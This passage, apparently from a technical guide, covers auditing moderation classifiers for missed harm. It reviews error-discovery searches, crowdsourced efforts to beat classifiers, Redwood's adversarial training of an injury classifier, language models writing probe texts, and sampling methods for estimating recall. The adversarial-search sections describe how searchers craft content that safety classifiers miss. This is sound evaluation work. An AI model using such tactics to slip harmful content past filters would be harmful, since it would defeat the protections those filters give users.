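The reader takes the next message from group C, even though they have found nothing harmful there. After two more harmless messages from C, the group's priority falls below A's, and the reader returns to A.

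The refinement accounts for groups running out of misses. It weights each old result by the number of items left in the group now, divided by the number left when the reader got that result. A group that was productive early on therefore doesn't keep its high average after the reader has checked most of its items.

The method works only if the misses cluster in certain groups and the features used for grouping can separate those groups from the rest. If the misses are spread evenly, the method is no better than reading items at random.

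Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on film and product reviews, sentences from film websites, and photographs of cats and dogs. On the photographs, it came closer to the highest possible total reward than reading items at random or starting with the least certain ones. But in three of the four tests, the researchers created the errors by leaving whole subgroups out of the training data. For instance, the only dogs in the photo classifier's training data were black, so it labelled white dogs as cats. This made the misses almost certain to cluster, so the tests don't show whether misses cluster as strongly in ordinary moderation.

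The method also has a problem when harm is rare. In the tests, the reader could check 20% of the items, which would be 180,000 messages in the lowest group of the example. With a budget of 3,000 messages, the bonus would far outweigh the differences in yield. If the method treated the three score groups as its slot machines, it would read about 1,200 messages from the top group and 900 from each of the others, and find only about 25 misses. The method makes more sense for messages that a language model has already flagged, because misses are much more common among them.

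### Rewarding different kinds of miss

The bandit method gives the same reward for the tenth copy of a familiar error as for the first example of a new one. On the cat and dog photographs, three of the first five errors it found were on pictures of similar-looking cats. Bansal and Weld (2018) criticise this reward scheme in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*. They add that the method ignores how well the misses show the extent of a weakness and whether the weakness affects many items or few.

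They propose a measure that credits each miss for the items that resemble it:

coverage = Σ over all items of (classifier's confidence × similarity to the nearest miss found)

Suppose a collection has six messages about football and four about cooking. Similarity is 1 within a topic and 0 between topics, and the classifier is fully confident about every message. Finding two misses about football gives a coverage of 6, while finding one about football and one about cooking gives 10. The bandit method would count two misses in both cases.

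Their search chooses the item with the highest expected increase in coverage, which requires an estimate of how likely each item is to be a miss. It starts with an estimate based on the classifier's confidence, and updates it for each cluster of similar items:

estimate = (λ × starting estimate + misses found in the cluster) / (λ + items read in the cluster)

Here λ controls how quickly the evidence overrides the starting estimate. If λ is 10 and the starting estimate is 2%, one miss in five readings raises the estimate to 8%.

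On the same four kinds of data as the earlier study, this search achieved 24% to 46% more coverage than the bandit method. That comparison favours the new search, because the bandit method was designed to maximise a different quantity. Bansal and Weld also report that their search did better than reading the least certain items first on all four datasets.

### Is it better to read the least certain items first?

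Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, found the opposite. On all four datasets, reading the least certain items first typically achieved higher coverage than the search designed to maximise coverage. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 items from each dataset and limited each search to 100 items.

They suggest that the reason is how coverage is measured. A miss counts towards coverage if it is close to items the classifier is confident about, even if the classifier is uncertain about the miss itself. Misses are easier to find among uncertain items, so a simple search finds more of them, and their number outweighs their lack of variety.

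The two studies aren't exactly comparable, because Bansal and Weld searched collections of up to 5,000 items and the classifier for photographs had a different design. But the 1,000 repetitions make it unlikely that Maurer and Bennette got lucky samples, and their result is a good reason to try the simple search before a complicated one.

They also propose a different test, the standardised discovery ratio:

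ratio = misses found / misses expected from the classifier's confidence

If a reader checks 100 items that the classifier was 80% confident about, they should expect to find 20 errors. Finding 40 gives a ratio of errors found to errors expected of 2, while a ratio above 1 suggests that the classifier is overconfident about those items. By this measure, all the searches did about equally well on two datasets. On the other two, where the classifier was most overconfident about high-confidence items, a new search that Maurer and Bennette designed usually did best. On the photographs, its median ratio was 1.6 times that of reading the least certain items first and 1.2 times that of the coverage search.

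The ranking of the searches therefore depends on the measure, and a search can do well on any of the three without revealing much.

| Measure | What it rewards | How a search can do well without revealing much |
|---|---|---|
| Number of misses, minus reading effort | Yield | By finding many versions of the same miss |
| Coverage | Misses that resemble many other items | By finding many misses that the classifier was barely confident about |
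| Discovery ratio | More misses than the confidence implies | By finding one miss by luck where the scores imply almost none |

The last problem is serious when harm is rare. Suppose the lowest 900,000 messages in the example have an average score of 0.0001. If the scores are right, reading 3,000 of them should turn up 0.3 misses on average, so finding just one by chance gives a ratio of 3.3. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, add that a ratio above 1 doesn't prove overconfidence when a search has chosen the items, because they aren't a random sample.

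The number of misses is the right measure for an investigator who wants to remove as many harmful messages as possible. Coverage is more important for someone who wants to know what the classifier fails to recognise, and the discovery ratio is most useful to someone who relies on the scores as probabilities. None of the three accounts for how serious the harm is.

This dispute has little bearing on the 40 confident misses in the example. In the studies, an error was confident if the classifier was more than 65% sure, so harmful messages with scores as high as 0.35 would count as confident misses. Starting with the messages the classifier is least sure about is a good way to find those, but in the example a reviewer would have to read 98,600 messages before reaching the lowest-scoring group.

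### When to stop

A simple rule is to decide in advance how many messages are worth reading to find one more miss, and to leave a source after reading three times that many in a row without finding one. If the limit is 100, the investigator stops after 300 harmless messages in a row and moves to the next source, for example from the top group to the messages that a language model flagged lower down. If 1 message in 100 is a miss and the investigator reads the source in random order, 300 messages would contain no misses only about 5% of the time.

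For coverage, the investigator can sort the misses into kinds and estimate the chance that the next one will be new:

chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / misses found

If 60 misses fall into eight kinds, and three kinds have only one example each, the chance that the next miss is of a new kind is about 3 / 60, or 5%. Finding a new kind would take about 20 more misses, or 1,000 more messages from the top group. The estimate depends on how finely the investigator divides the kinds, so it is best to define them before counting.

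Neither rule proves that little harm remains. The lowest group in the example would pass the first rule about 99% of the time, despite its 40 misses. If 300 random messages from that group are all harmless, up to 1% of the group, or 9,000 messages, could still be harmful. Estimating the total requires a different kind of sample (see "How many harmful cases were missed?"). The second rule applies only to misses that the same search could find. The 5% chance from the top group does not apply to the kinds of harm in the lowest group, and people may have to look for those by writing new examples (see "Can people find misses that sampling does not reach?").

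## Can people find misses that sampling does not reach?

Of the 300 missed cases in the example, 40 score so low that a reader would have to go through about 22,500 similarly low-scoring messages to find one. People can also start from what they know about abuse. Someone who has moderated a school forum may know a dozen ways pupils exclude each other without using a rude word, and can check in minutes how the classifier scores them. Researchers have recruited people to search for errors this way, by finding existing items or writing new ones. These people found errors that ordinary sampling rarely reached, but the kind of error depended heavily on what the researchers rewarded.

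### Paying people to beat the classifier

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) tested this approach on two classifiers, one for web pages with hate speech and one for pages with adult content. Such classifiers help advertisers keep their ads off these pages.

Random sampling finds very few misses here. Fewer than 1 web page in 1,000 contains hate speech, so a classifier that is right about 95% of pages of each kind misses roughly 1 page in 20,000. A person reading random pages would come across about 1,000 false positives for every miss. (The paper has "95% error rate" at this point, but its figures work only if 95% is the accuracy.)

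The first version of the task failed because workers had to wait too long for results. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, submitted the addresses of pages they expected the classifier to get wrong. They earned 1 cent for every five addresses, plus up to 50 cents for each error they found. Trusted judges had to check each page before the worker learned the result. This took from a few minutes to a few hours, so workers couldn't tell whether they were doing well.

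In the second version, workers saw the classifier's verdict immediately and received a provisional bonus, which became final once the judges agreed. But workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier wrongly flagged, because these were much easier to find than hate speech it missed. Some also cheated by submitting random pages and always claiming that the classifier was wrong.

The researchers then split the task in two. In one task, people looked only for offensive pages that the classifier had passed, and in the other, only for harmless pages that it had flagged. This made the instructions easier to follow and let the software quickly reject any page that didn't fit the task. The final version also scaled the bonus to the classifier's confidence in its mistake. An offensive page earned the full 50 cents if the classifier had rated it as certainly harmless, and less if it had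 only narrowly passed.

Attenberg and colleagues compared the workers' submissions with a standard quality check, which draws an equal number of random pages from each score band.

| Classifier | Errors among pages drawn from score bands | Errors among workers' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | over 25% |

A quarter of the errors that workers found were offensive pages that the classifier had labelled harmless with 100% confidence. Roughly 1 submission in 15 was such a page. Most of the errors from the score bands were pages that the classifier got only narrowly wrong.

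Workers saw the classifier's verdict before submitting a page, so they could drop pages that it got right. The 27% leaves out those pages and the time spent finding them, so the percentages don't show that workers found errors three times as fast as readers. The method was still cheap. At the published rates, each hate speech error cost at most about 51 cents in payments to workers, plus the cost of judging about four submissions.

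The researchers also checked whether the errors followed patterns. A model trained on some of the errors the workers found could tell misses from false positives fairly well among the rest, which suggests that these errors were not isolated. The model did poorly on errors found by sampling from the score bands. A model trained on those errors also did poorly on the ones the workers found, so the two methods seem to find different kinds of mistake. Some of the consistency may come from the workers, because someone who has earned a bonus for one page has a good reason to look for similar pages.

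In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Ipeirotis says that a model is limited to the data it has, whereas people can think of cases missing from that data. By then he was using the approach to detect financial misconduct, and experienced analysts were inventing cases that nobody had caught before. For a content classifier, the equivalent of these analysts would be moderators or members of the groups targeted by the abuse.

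### Giving people a rule to break

Workers in *Beat the Machine* had to guess where the classifier was weak, whereas *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) gave its workers a starting point.

1. Software learns short rules that approximate when the classifier confidently chooses a certain class. For example, a film review that contains "best" but not "bad" might get a confident "positive".
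2. A worker sees a rule and a real item that fits it. If the classifier is wrong about the item, the worker reports the error.
3. If the classifier is right, the worker rewrites the item so that its correct label changes but the rule still applies.
4. If the worker can't do this, they reject the item.

An investigator looking for missed harm would choose the "harmless" class. Suppose the rule is that messages containing "thanks" but not "idiot" score close to 0, and the worker sees "Thanks for coming yesterday." The worker might change it to "Thanks for leaving early, the party got better once you'd gone." The rule predicts a low score for the new message, and submitting it to the classifier tests that prediction.

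Vandenhof and Law rated each search by the number of confident errors it found, minus a fixed penalty for each action a worker took. By this measure, their method beat the bandit method of Lakkaraju and colleagues by 67.5% on film reviews, 32.1% on food reviews and 68.5% on text messages classified as spam or not. The bandit method can find only errors already in the collection, whereas workers using Vandenhof and Law's method could also write new ones. Existing and newly written texts both contributed a substantial number of errors.

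The rules seem to have mattered more than the order in which workers saw them. Choosing rules at random worked about as well as using an algorithm to pick the most promising ones. Without any rules, workers did much worse on two of the three collections. The exception was the film reviews, where the rules were poor. Only 60.7% of the reviews that fitted them had received the confident verdict.

These tests were easier than a real investigation in two ways. Vandenhof and Law had deliberately biased the classifiers by removing a group of similar items from the training data, which created large blind spots to find. The classifiers also considered only which words appeared in a text, which made it easy to describe their behaviour with rules about words. A classifier built on a language model also responds to word order and context, so such rules may describe it less well.

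Harm is also rare, so a rule that every message in the example goes unflagged would almost always be right, but the workers would learn nothing from it. An investigator would get more useful rules by taking a labelled collection of harmful messages and looking for features that separate the low-scoring ones from the high-scoring ones.

### Measuring how long a search takes

Evaluators can also time searchers, on the assumption that a better classifier's misses take longer to find. Redwood Research did this with its classifier for injuries in stories. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers tried to make the classifier let almost no injuries through. They set the threshold at about 0.002, so low that the classifier flagged about a quarter of harmless story continuations.

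Of 100,033 random continuations, 2,447 contained an injury, and the first version of the classifier missed two of them. The researchers then retrained it on thousands of examples from people who had searched for misses, and the final version also missed two. They estimated that 3.0 of every 100,000 continuations the first version let through would contain an injury, compared with 2.2 for the final version. The 95% ranges were 0 to 7.0 and 0 to 5.6, so the test couldn't show which version was better. The ranges are wide because there were few misses and because some story openings counted for much more than others in the estimate.

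The researchers therefore also measured how long contractors took to produce a passage that described an injury but was missed by the classifier. Some contractors used editing software that showed the passage's current score and helped them find changes that would affect it.

| | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| With the software | 13 minutes per miss (95% range 12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
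| Without it | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

These times can distinguish the two versions, which the random test could not. Searching was also far faster than reading. The first version left about 72,700 continuations in the random test unflagged, and two of them were misses. A reader checking 180 an hour would need about 200 hours per miss.

For the main comparison with the software, the researchers randomly assigned each contractor a version of the classifier each day, without revealing which. Contractors clocked in and out, and the software clocked them out after five minutes of inactivity. Two other contractors checked whether each passage described an injury, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then divided the total working time by the number of confirmed misses. An investigator could use a similar procedure to compare two classifiers, or one classifier before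 and after an update.

In September 2022, Daniel Ziegler gave a less favourable account of the project in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. Retraining had not reduced the failure rate on random stories, and the classifier still missed some severe and explicit injuries. A team member using the editing software found one of these misses in about 40 minutes. The classifier scored it 0.10%, well below the threshold.

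Ziegler suspects that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier recognising signs that a passage was written by the contractors. Many contractors reused simple tactics they had found, and the team updated the classifier only once while collecting passages with the software. He suggests working in many small rounds and retraining after each, so that a tactic soon stops working and people have to try something else. An outside investigator can't retrain the classifier, but can stop accepting passages that use a tactic once there are enough examples of it.

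A longer search time therefore shows that a classifier's misses have become harder for certain people to find with certain methods. At Redwood, search time roughly doubled, but there was no detectable change in how often the classifier missed injuries in random stories.

### How rewards and instructions shape the search

Most of the contractors' passages at Redwood were borderline cases. Ziegler blames the instructions, which told contractors to get the score as low as possible while still describing an injury. The easiest way to do that is to describe something that barely counts as an injury. Many of the passages also seem to have been ambiguous, since labellers disagreed about 10.2% of them but only 0.4% of the random continuations.

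| Study | Reward or instruction | What people found |
|---|---|---|
| *Beat the Machine*, early version | A bonus for any error | Mostly harmless pages that the classifier had flagged |
| *Beat the Machine*, final version | A bigger bonus for more confident errors, with a separate task for missed harm | Many more confident misses |
| *Contradict the Machine* | Find or write an exception to a given rule | Confident errors, both existing and newly written |
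| Redwood's injury classifier | Get the lowest possible score while still describing an injury | Mostly borderline injuries, with many repeated tactics |

The final version of *Beat the Machine* could have the same problem as Redwood's instructions, because it also rewarded low scores regardless of how serious the harm was. Attenberg and colleagues assumed the correct label would never be disputed, so their results don't show how many of the confident misses were borderline.

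A bonus that rises with the classifier's confidence may also be too small to make confident misses worth looking for. Suppose a miss that the classifier was 60% confident about takes 5 minutes to find, and one that it was 100% confident about takes 15. If the bonus is proportional to confidence, the first pays 30 cents, or $3.60 an hour, and the second pays 50 cents, or $2 an hour, so a sensible worker will look for the less confident misses.

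Ziegler thinks that rewarding contractors for severe injuries would have given the team a better chance of eliminating the worst failures. The coverage measure that Bansal and Weld propose suggests paying less for repeats. An investigator could combine both ideas with the original bonus:

pay = 50 cents × (1 − score) × harm rating / 2^(earlier finds of the same kind)

Here, readers who don't know the classifier's score rate harm from 0 to 1. The table shows what three submissions would earn.

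| Submission | Score | Harm rating | Earlier finds of the same kind | Pay based on score alone | Pay under the combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline insult | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0 | 49 cents | 10 cents |
| Clear threat | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0 | 35 cents | 32 cents |
| Another clear threat, using a familiar tactic | 0.04 | 0.9 | 3 | 48 cents | 5 cents |

Paying by score alone rewards the borderline insult most and the new kind of threat least. The combined rule reverses this, but none of these studies tested such a rule. Workers would also need to know in advance what counts as the same kind, and some would probably dispute the harm ratings.

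### Can language models do the searching?

A language model can write test messages much faster than people can, but somebody still has to decide whether each one is harmful. Ziegler and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to train a model to search for misses. They couldn't rely on the model's judgment, because a model that recognised injuries better than their classifier could have replaced the classifier. Instead, they rewarded the model for writing passages that two classifiers disagreed about. The classifiers often disagreed only because one had flagged a harmless passage. The passages also became repetitive, and the team dropped the idea without evaluating it rigorously.

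That problem is less serious for an outsider investigating a small, cheap classifier, because a much stronger language model may be available. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) used GPT-3.5 to look for weaknesses in classifiers built on two less capable models, BERT and Llama 2, and compared it with 168 people doing the same work.

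The people and GPT-3.5 each did three things:

1. They studied a confident error and suggested what had caused it, in terms general enough to cover similar errors.
2. They suggested a different cause that might produce errors nobody had found yet.
3. They wrote new examples to fit both suggestions.

The researchers added the new examples to the training data and counted how many confident errors remained, meaning errors where the classifier was at least 65% sure. Many of these errors came from software that altered words or letters in the test items.

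On average, confident errors fell by 22.4% with GPT-3.5's examples and 15.8% with people's. The people's work cost $1,072, and GPT-3.5's cost $46. The classifiers' overall accuracy hardly changed.

People did better when they understood the task. On a task of judging whether two sentences meant the same thing, retraining BERT on people's examples reduced its confident errors by 35%, compared with 8% for GPT-3.5's examples. One person noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" had turned a date into a Bible reference, which GPT-3.5 missed. But several people misunderstood a task about logical relations between texts, and in one test on that task, confident errors rose by 5.5% after retraining on people's examples.

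None of the three tasks involved content moderation, and the study measured how well the examples repaired a classifier, not how many new weaknesses each searcher found. Lippmann and colleagues acknowledge that the fall in errors is only indirect evidence that the new examples reached blind spots. The second step is still useful to an outsider who can't retrain the classifier. A language model can use a few known misses to suggest other kinds of message that the classifier might miss, and the investigator can write harmless and harmful versions of each to test. GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, so its results probably understate what a model can now contribute. It still makes sense to include some searchers who know the kind of abuse in question.

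### From written misses to real ones

When someone writes a harmful case that the classifier misses, the investigator learns what to look for in the collection, as with a failed functional test. The written case isn't itself one of the 300 missed cases in the example.

Suppose people discover that the classifier gives very low scores to messages telling someone that a group has a new chat without them. The investigator searches the 900,000 lowest-scoring messages for mentions of a new chat or group and finds 2,000. Reading them takes about 11 hours and turns up 10 harmful messages, a quarter of the 40 confident misses among the 900,000. That is one miss per 200 messages read, over 100 times the rate from reading the 900,000 at random.

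Software can do some of this work. Han, Dong and Demartini's *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* describes a later version of *Beat the Machine* in which people first identify patterns among confident errors. A second classifier then learns those patterns and looks for more errors that fit them.

Images need a different approach because making a new picture is much harder than writing a sentence. Han and colleagues also consider it difficult to search the web for suitable images on a large scale. It is more practical to have people search an existing collection. A 2020 competition used Open Images, a public collection of photographs, and rewarded participants for finding images that classifiers got wrong. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* reports that the organisers received 13,000 submissions and used them to identify common types of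 failure.

People can also help without looking for errors. Han and colleagues used descriptions that people had written of images. Their software compared each image's closest matches according to the classifier with its closest matches according to the descriptions, and flagged the image as a likely error if the two sets were very different. For instance, a classifier trained without aeroplanes may group them with birds, but people describe the two differently. The researchers created such gaps on purpose by leaving three of six kinds of object out of the training data. In *What Should You Know?*, one group of people lists what a classifier should have learned in order to recognise a scene, and another describes what it seems to have learned. Differences between the two point to possible blind spots.

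### Why successful submissions don't give an error rate

The 27% in *Beat the Machine* is a share of the pages that workers chose to submit, and they chose those pages because they expected the classifier to be wrong. The figure is therefore not the false negative rate for hate speech, which is the share of all hate speech that the classifier misses.

Suppose searchers try 500 messages on the classifier in the example and submit the 100 that look harmful to them and score below the threshold. Readers agree that 60 of these are harmful, so the success rate is 60%. If the searchers had been stricter about what counts as harmful, they might have submitted only 70 messages, of which readers confirmed 56, for a success rate of 80%. The classifier's false negative rate on the million messages is 30% in both cases.

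These figures were far apart in Redwood's data. Contractors could submit a passage only if it scored below a set level and they believed it described an injury. Labellers agreed with them on 46% of the training passages written without the software, and on 84% of the final test passages written with it. These percentages mostly reflect how contractors and labellers interpreted the rules. The classifier under attack had missed 100% of the final test passages that labellers confirmed, because the software didn't accept any that it had caught. On random stories, the same classifiers missed about 0.1% of injuries.

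*Safety-Flag* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of all the harmful items in the paper's test collection, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. These false negative rates apply only to that collection.

Searching the collection can set a minimum for the number of misses. If searchers find 25 different misses among the 998,600 unflagged messages, and the classifier has correctly flagged 700, its recall can't be higher than 700 / 725, or about 97%. Messages that the searchers wrote themselves don't count towards the 25. Finding no misses wouldn't set a maximum for the number of misses, because the searchers might have overlooked the same kinds of harm as the people who built the classifier.

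## How many harmful cases were missed?

To calculate recall, an investigator needs to know how many harmful messages the classifier flagged and how many it missed. The first number is easy to get in the example, because reading all 1,400 flagged messages takes about eight hours and shows that 700 are harmful. Reading all 998,600 unflagged messages isn't practical, so the investigator estimates elusion, the share of them that are harmful, from a sample. Recall then follows from precision and elusion:

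recall = (flagged × precision) / (flagged × precision + unflagged × elusion)

A precision of 50% and an elusion of 0.03% give 700 harmful messages flagged and 300 missed, so recall is 700 / (700 + 300), or 70%. An error in elusion usually changes recall much more than an error in precision. If 800 of the flagged messages were harmful instead of 700, recall would be 73%. If there were 1,000 misses instead of 300, it would be 41%.

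### What a random sample shows

The simplest way to estimate the number of missed cases is to read a random sample of unflagged messages and multiply the harmful share by 998,600, the total number of unflagged messages. A sample of 3,000 contains 0.9 missed cases on average.

| Misses in the sample | How often this happens | Estimated total misses | Estimated recall | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
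| 0 | 41% | 0 | 100% | 41% |
| 1 | 37% | 333 | 68% | 31% |
| 2 | 16% | 666 | 51% | 25% |
| 3 | 5% | 999 | 41% | 21% |

The last column uses a 95% upper bound on elusion. If elusion were p, the chance of drawing 3,000 harmless messages in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. A sample with no misses is therefore compatible with an elusion of up to 0.1%, or about 1,000 misses. This bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of messages read.

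Without the last column, a small sample makes a classifier look better. A sample of 300 messages would contain no misses 91% of the time. The estimated recall would then be 100%, although the true recall could be as low as 7%. Webber (2012) points out in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that people who evaluate their own system and report only the estimate have an incentive to read a smaller sample.

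A precise estimate from random sampling is very expensive. To get within 20% of the true elusion with 95% probability, the investigator needs about this many labels:

labels = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − elusion) / elusion

In the example, the required sample is about 320,000 messages. Because that is a third of all the unflagged messages, the finite population correction reduces it to about 240,000, which would still take more than 1,300 hours to review.

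### Intervals for recall

Estimates of recall tend to be too high when misses are rare. In an example from Webber, who studied searches for relevant documents, a search returns 2,000 documents, including 1,000 of the 4,000 relevant ones, so recall is 25%. Someone who reads 100 of the returned documents and 100 of the 100,000 others will estimate recall at 31% on average. In the running example, samples of 3,000 unflagged messages give an average recall estimate of 76%, when the true figure is 70%. The elusion estimates are right on average, but the 41% of samples with no misses all give a recall estimate of 100%.

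The usual way to show uncertainty is to add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, which assumes that the estimates follow a bell curve. With one miss in 3,000, this gives a recall between 25% and 111%. With no misses, it gives exactly 100%, with no uncertainty. Webber found an upper limit of 107% for one system in a 2009 evaluation of legal document searches. In simulations based on such searches, 95% intervals of this kind contained the true recall only 86% of the time on average.

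After comparing nine methods, Webber recommends this one:

1. For the flagged and unflagged items separately, add 0.5 to the number of harmful items in the sample and 0.5 to the number of harmless ones.
2. Use a beta-binomial distribution with these counts to describe how many harmful items the rest of the group may contain.
3. Draw a possible total from each distribution and calculate recall. Webber repeats this 40,000 times.
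4. Sort the results and discard the lowest and highest 2.5%. If the unflagged sample contained no misses, set the upper limit to 100%.

With the 700 true positives known, one miss in 3,000 gives a recall interval from about 31% to 95%, and no misses gives about 46% to 100%. These intervals are wide, but they contained the true recall about 95% of the time in all three of Webber's simulated settings. That rate is an average over many situations, so a guarantee in every situation requires a stricter bound, such as the one in the table above.

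Webber also found that using 20% of the labels on returned documents and 80% on the rest gave intervals close to the narrowest possible, though this leaves fewer labels for estimating precision.

### Sampling each score group separately

Stratified sampling uses the scores to get a better estimate from the same amount of reading. The investigator divides the unflagged messages into groups by score, reads a random sample from each, and adds up the estimates:

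estimated misses = Σ group size × (misses found / messages read)

The estimate is right on average even if the scores are poor, because people judge the messages and each group counts according to its size. Poor scores only make the estimate less precise. If p is the share of a group that is harmful, the variance is:

variance = Σ group size² × (1 − messages read / group size) × p(1 − p) / messages read

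The standard error is the square root of this. The term in the first brackets matters only when the investigator reads a large part of a group, and the figures below leave it out. (Wei, Zufall and Jia's paper on accuracy reporting prints that term squared, apparently by mistake, since Webber's version isn't.)

For a fixed amount of reading, the variance is lowest when the number of messages read in each group is proportional to:

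group size × √(p(1 − p))

The table compares three ways of reading 3,000 messages, using the groups from "Where should you look for harmful cases among the unflagged items?".

| Group | Misses | Read under random sampling | Read under equal allocation | Read under optimal allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring 10,000 | 200 | about 30 | 1,000 | 433 |
| Next 88,600 | 60 | about 266 | 1,000 | 712 |
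| Lowest-scoring 900,000 | 40 | about 2,704 | 1,000 | 1,855 |
| **Standard error of the total** | | **316** | **208** | **177** |

Random sampling would need about 9,500 messages to match the optimal allocation's standard error of 177. That error is still large compared with 300 misses. The lowest-scoring group contains only 40 of those misses but accounts for 62% of the variance under optimal allocation and 83% under equal allocation.

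The estimate depends heavily on whether the sample includes a miss from the lowest group, because each message read there represents 485 messages under the optimal allocation. More than half the time, the investigator will find no misses in the lower two groups and will estimate the total at about 200 and recall at 78%. If the sample includes one of the 40 confident misses, the estimated total rises by 485 and estimated recall falls to about 51%.

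A sample with no misses also makes the estimate for the lowest group look more certain than it is. The formula gives a variance of zero, although a sample of 1,855 harmless messages is compatible with as many as 1,450 misses among the group's 900,000 messages. Webber's method avoids this false certainty, but the 0.5 it adds has a large effect on the estimate. Adding 0.5 implies about 240 misses in the lowest group on average, while adding 1 would imply about 485. The true number is 40, so the investigator should show how much of the estimated total comes from the choice of added constant.

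An early use of the method on text showed this dependence on assumptions. *Bayesian Stratified Sampling to Assess Corpus Utility* (Hochberg, Scovel and colleagues, 1998) estimated how many of the 45,820 items in an electronic edition of the *Federal Register*, a US government publication, were real documents rather than title pages, indexes or blanks. A short script divided the items into 42,376 likely documents and 3,444 likely fragments. Reading 185 of the first group and 15 of the second narrowed the 95% range from over 3,100 documents wide to under 1,000. The script was right about all 200, although the researchers knew it made mistakes. The sample therefore contained none of the errors they needed to count, and the range depended partly on what they had expected to find in each group.

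### Testing the method on a comment filter

The optimal allocation depends on the share of harm in each group, which the investigator is trying to estimate. Wei and colleagues therefore start with a rough estimate from a pilot, a small random sample of each group. They add one imaginary harmful item and one imaginary harmless item to each pilot, so that every group appears to need some further reading.

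They tested this on the keyword filter described in the first section, which had an accuracy of nearly 95% but a recall of 33%. It removed comments containing any of the ten words that best predicted toxicity in news comments. Of the roughly 57,000 comments it removed, 58% were toxic, as were 4.1% of the comments it left up. All 1.7 million comments in the collection already had labels, so the researchers could hide the labels, reveal a few at a time as if someone were reading the comments, and count how many they needed to estimate elusion to within 20% of its true value. An estimate that close would place recall between 28.9% and 37.9%.

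| Method | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,247 |
| Groups based on a simple word-counting model | 1,242 |
| Groups based on RoBERTa, a small language model | 940 |
| RoBERTa with ideal groups and allocation | 353 |

The method in the last row requires knowing all the labels in advance, so it is only a benchmark. The two practical methods above it used eight groups of equal size and a pilot of 50 comments per group. Groups of equal size worked better than groups covering equal ranges of scores. More groups helped when the allocation was ideal, but in practice each extra group needed its own pilot, and with too many groups the pilots used more labels than they saved.

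These savings of 45% to 58% may not carry over to very rare harm. In the running example, a pilot of 50 messages from each of the three groups would typically find one miss in the top group and none in the others. With the imaginary items added, the lowest group would appear to be about 2% harmful and would get about 90% of the reading. The standard error would be around 270, worse than the 208 from reading 1,000 messages in each group. Wei and colleagues similarly found that larger pilots and fewer groups were needed when harm was rarer.

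### Estimating recall on Reddit

Wei and colleagues then estimated how many personal attacks moderators removed from six Reddit communities in December 2022. They collected up to 100,000 comments from each and read 400 of those still visible, 50 from each of eight score groups. They had no complete record of the removed comments, so they assumed that every removed comment was a personal attack, which makes their recall figures upper limits.

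| Community | Attacks among visible comments | Comments removed | Recall, at most | Labels saved compared with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.00% | 0.77% | 10% | 26% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 0.70% | 13% | 33% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 0.75% | 15% | 15% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.00% | 0.89% | 18% | 42% |
| r/sex | 3.00% | 2.06% | 41% | 30% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.50% | 7.65% | 84% | 33% |

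The 84% for r/legaladvice is probably far too high, because moderators there remove many comments for being off topic. The 10% for r/politics is more informative, because even if every removed comment was a personal attack, moderators left about nine in ten attacks visible. The figures include removals by people as well as by software, so they don't measure an automatic classifier's recall.

The published uncertainty ranges also appear too narrow. Wei and colleagues put recall on r/legaladvice between 81% and 86%, based on six attacks among 400 visible comments. But they also calculate that estimating the share of attacks there to within 20% of its true value would take about 5,000 labels. By that calculation, 400 labels would give a range of roughly 76% to 93%. The large gap between r/politics and r/legaladvice remains after this correction, but the order of communities with similar figures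 may not hold.

### Giving each message its own chance of selection

Importance sampling replaces the score groups with a separate chance of selection for each message. Each miss then counts as 1 divided by its chance of selection:

estimated misses = Σ over misses found of (1 / chance of selection)

A sampled miss that had a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 misses, and one that had a 1 in 10,000 chance counts as 10,000. When harm is rare, the estimate is most precise for a given sample size if each message's chance of selection is roughly proportional to the square root of its probability of being a miss. A message 100 times as likely to be a miss should therefore have ten times the chance of selection. Every message needs some chance of selection, or the estimate will leave out whole kinds of harm.

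Webber mentions the difficulty that calculating the standard error requires the chance that each pair of messages is in the sample together. This is solved if software decides independently whether to sample each message, because the chance for a pair is then the product of the two separate chances. Webber's other difficulty remains, which is that a sample with no misses is no more informative than under simple random sampling. A single miss with a very low chance of selection can also still account for most of the estimated total.

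The 2026 system described earlier, which uses risk scores to guide its daily sample of posts, applies a similar idea.

### Using a language model's labels

A language model could label all 998,600 unflagged messages, but its mistakes would make a simple count of misses far too high. At the rates calculated earlier, Gemini 3.5 would flag 15,600 of the messages, including 200 of the 300 misses. Treating all 15,600 as misses would put the classifier's recall at 4%.

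Prediction-powered inference corrects the model's count using a random sample that people have also labelled. With harmful as 1 and harmless as 0, the estimate is:

estimated misses = model's count − unflagged messages × average of (model's label − human label)

This is right on average whatever mistakes the model makes, but it can be very imprecise. With 3,000 human labels, the standard error in the example would be about 2,250, seven times what it would be without the model. The sample would contain about 46 of the model's false positives, and random variation in that number would be much larger than the 0.9 real misses expected in the sample. The correction helps only if the model disagrees with people on fewer messages than there are misses. Since Gemini overlooks 100 misses, it could wrongly flag at most about 200 harmless messages for the correction to help, which is a false positive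 rate of 0.02% instead of 1.5%.

A tuned version gives the model's labels less weight when they are unreliable. That prevents the damage here, but reduces the standard error only from 316 to 315.

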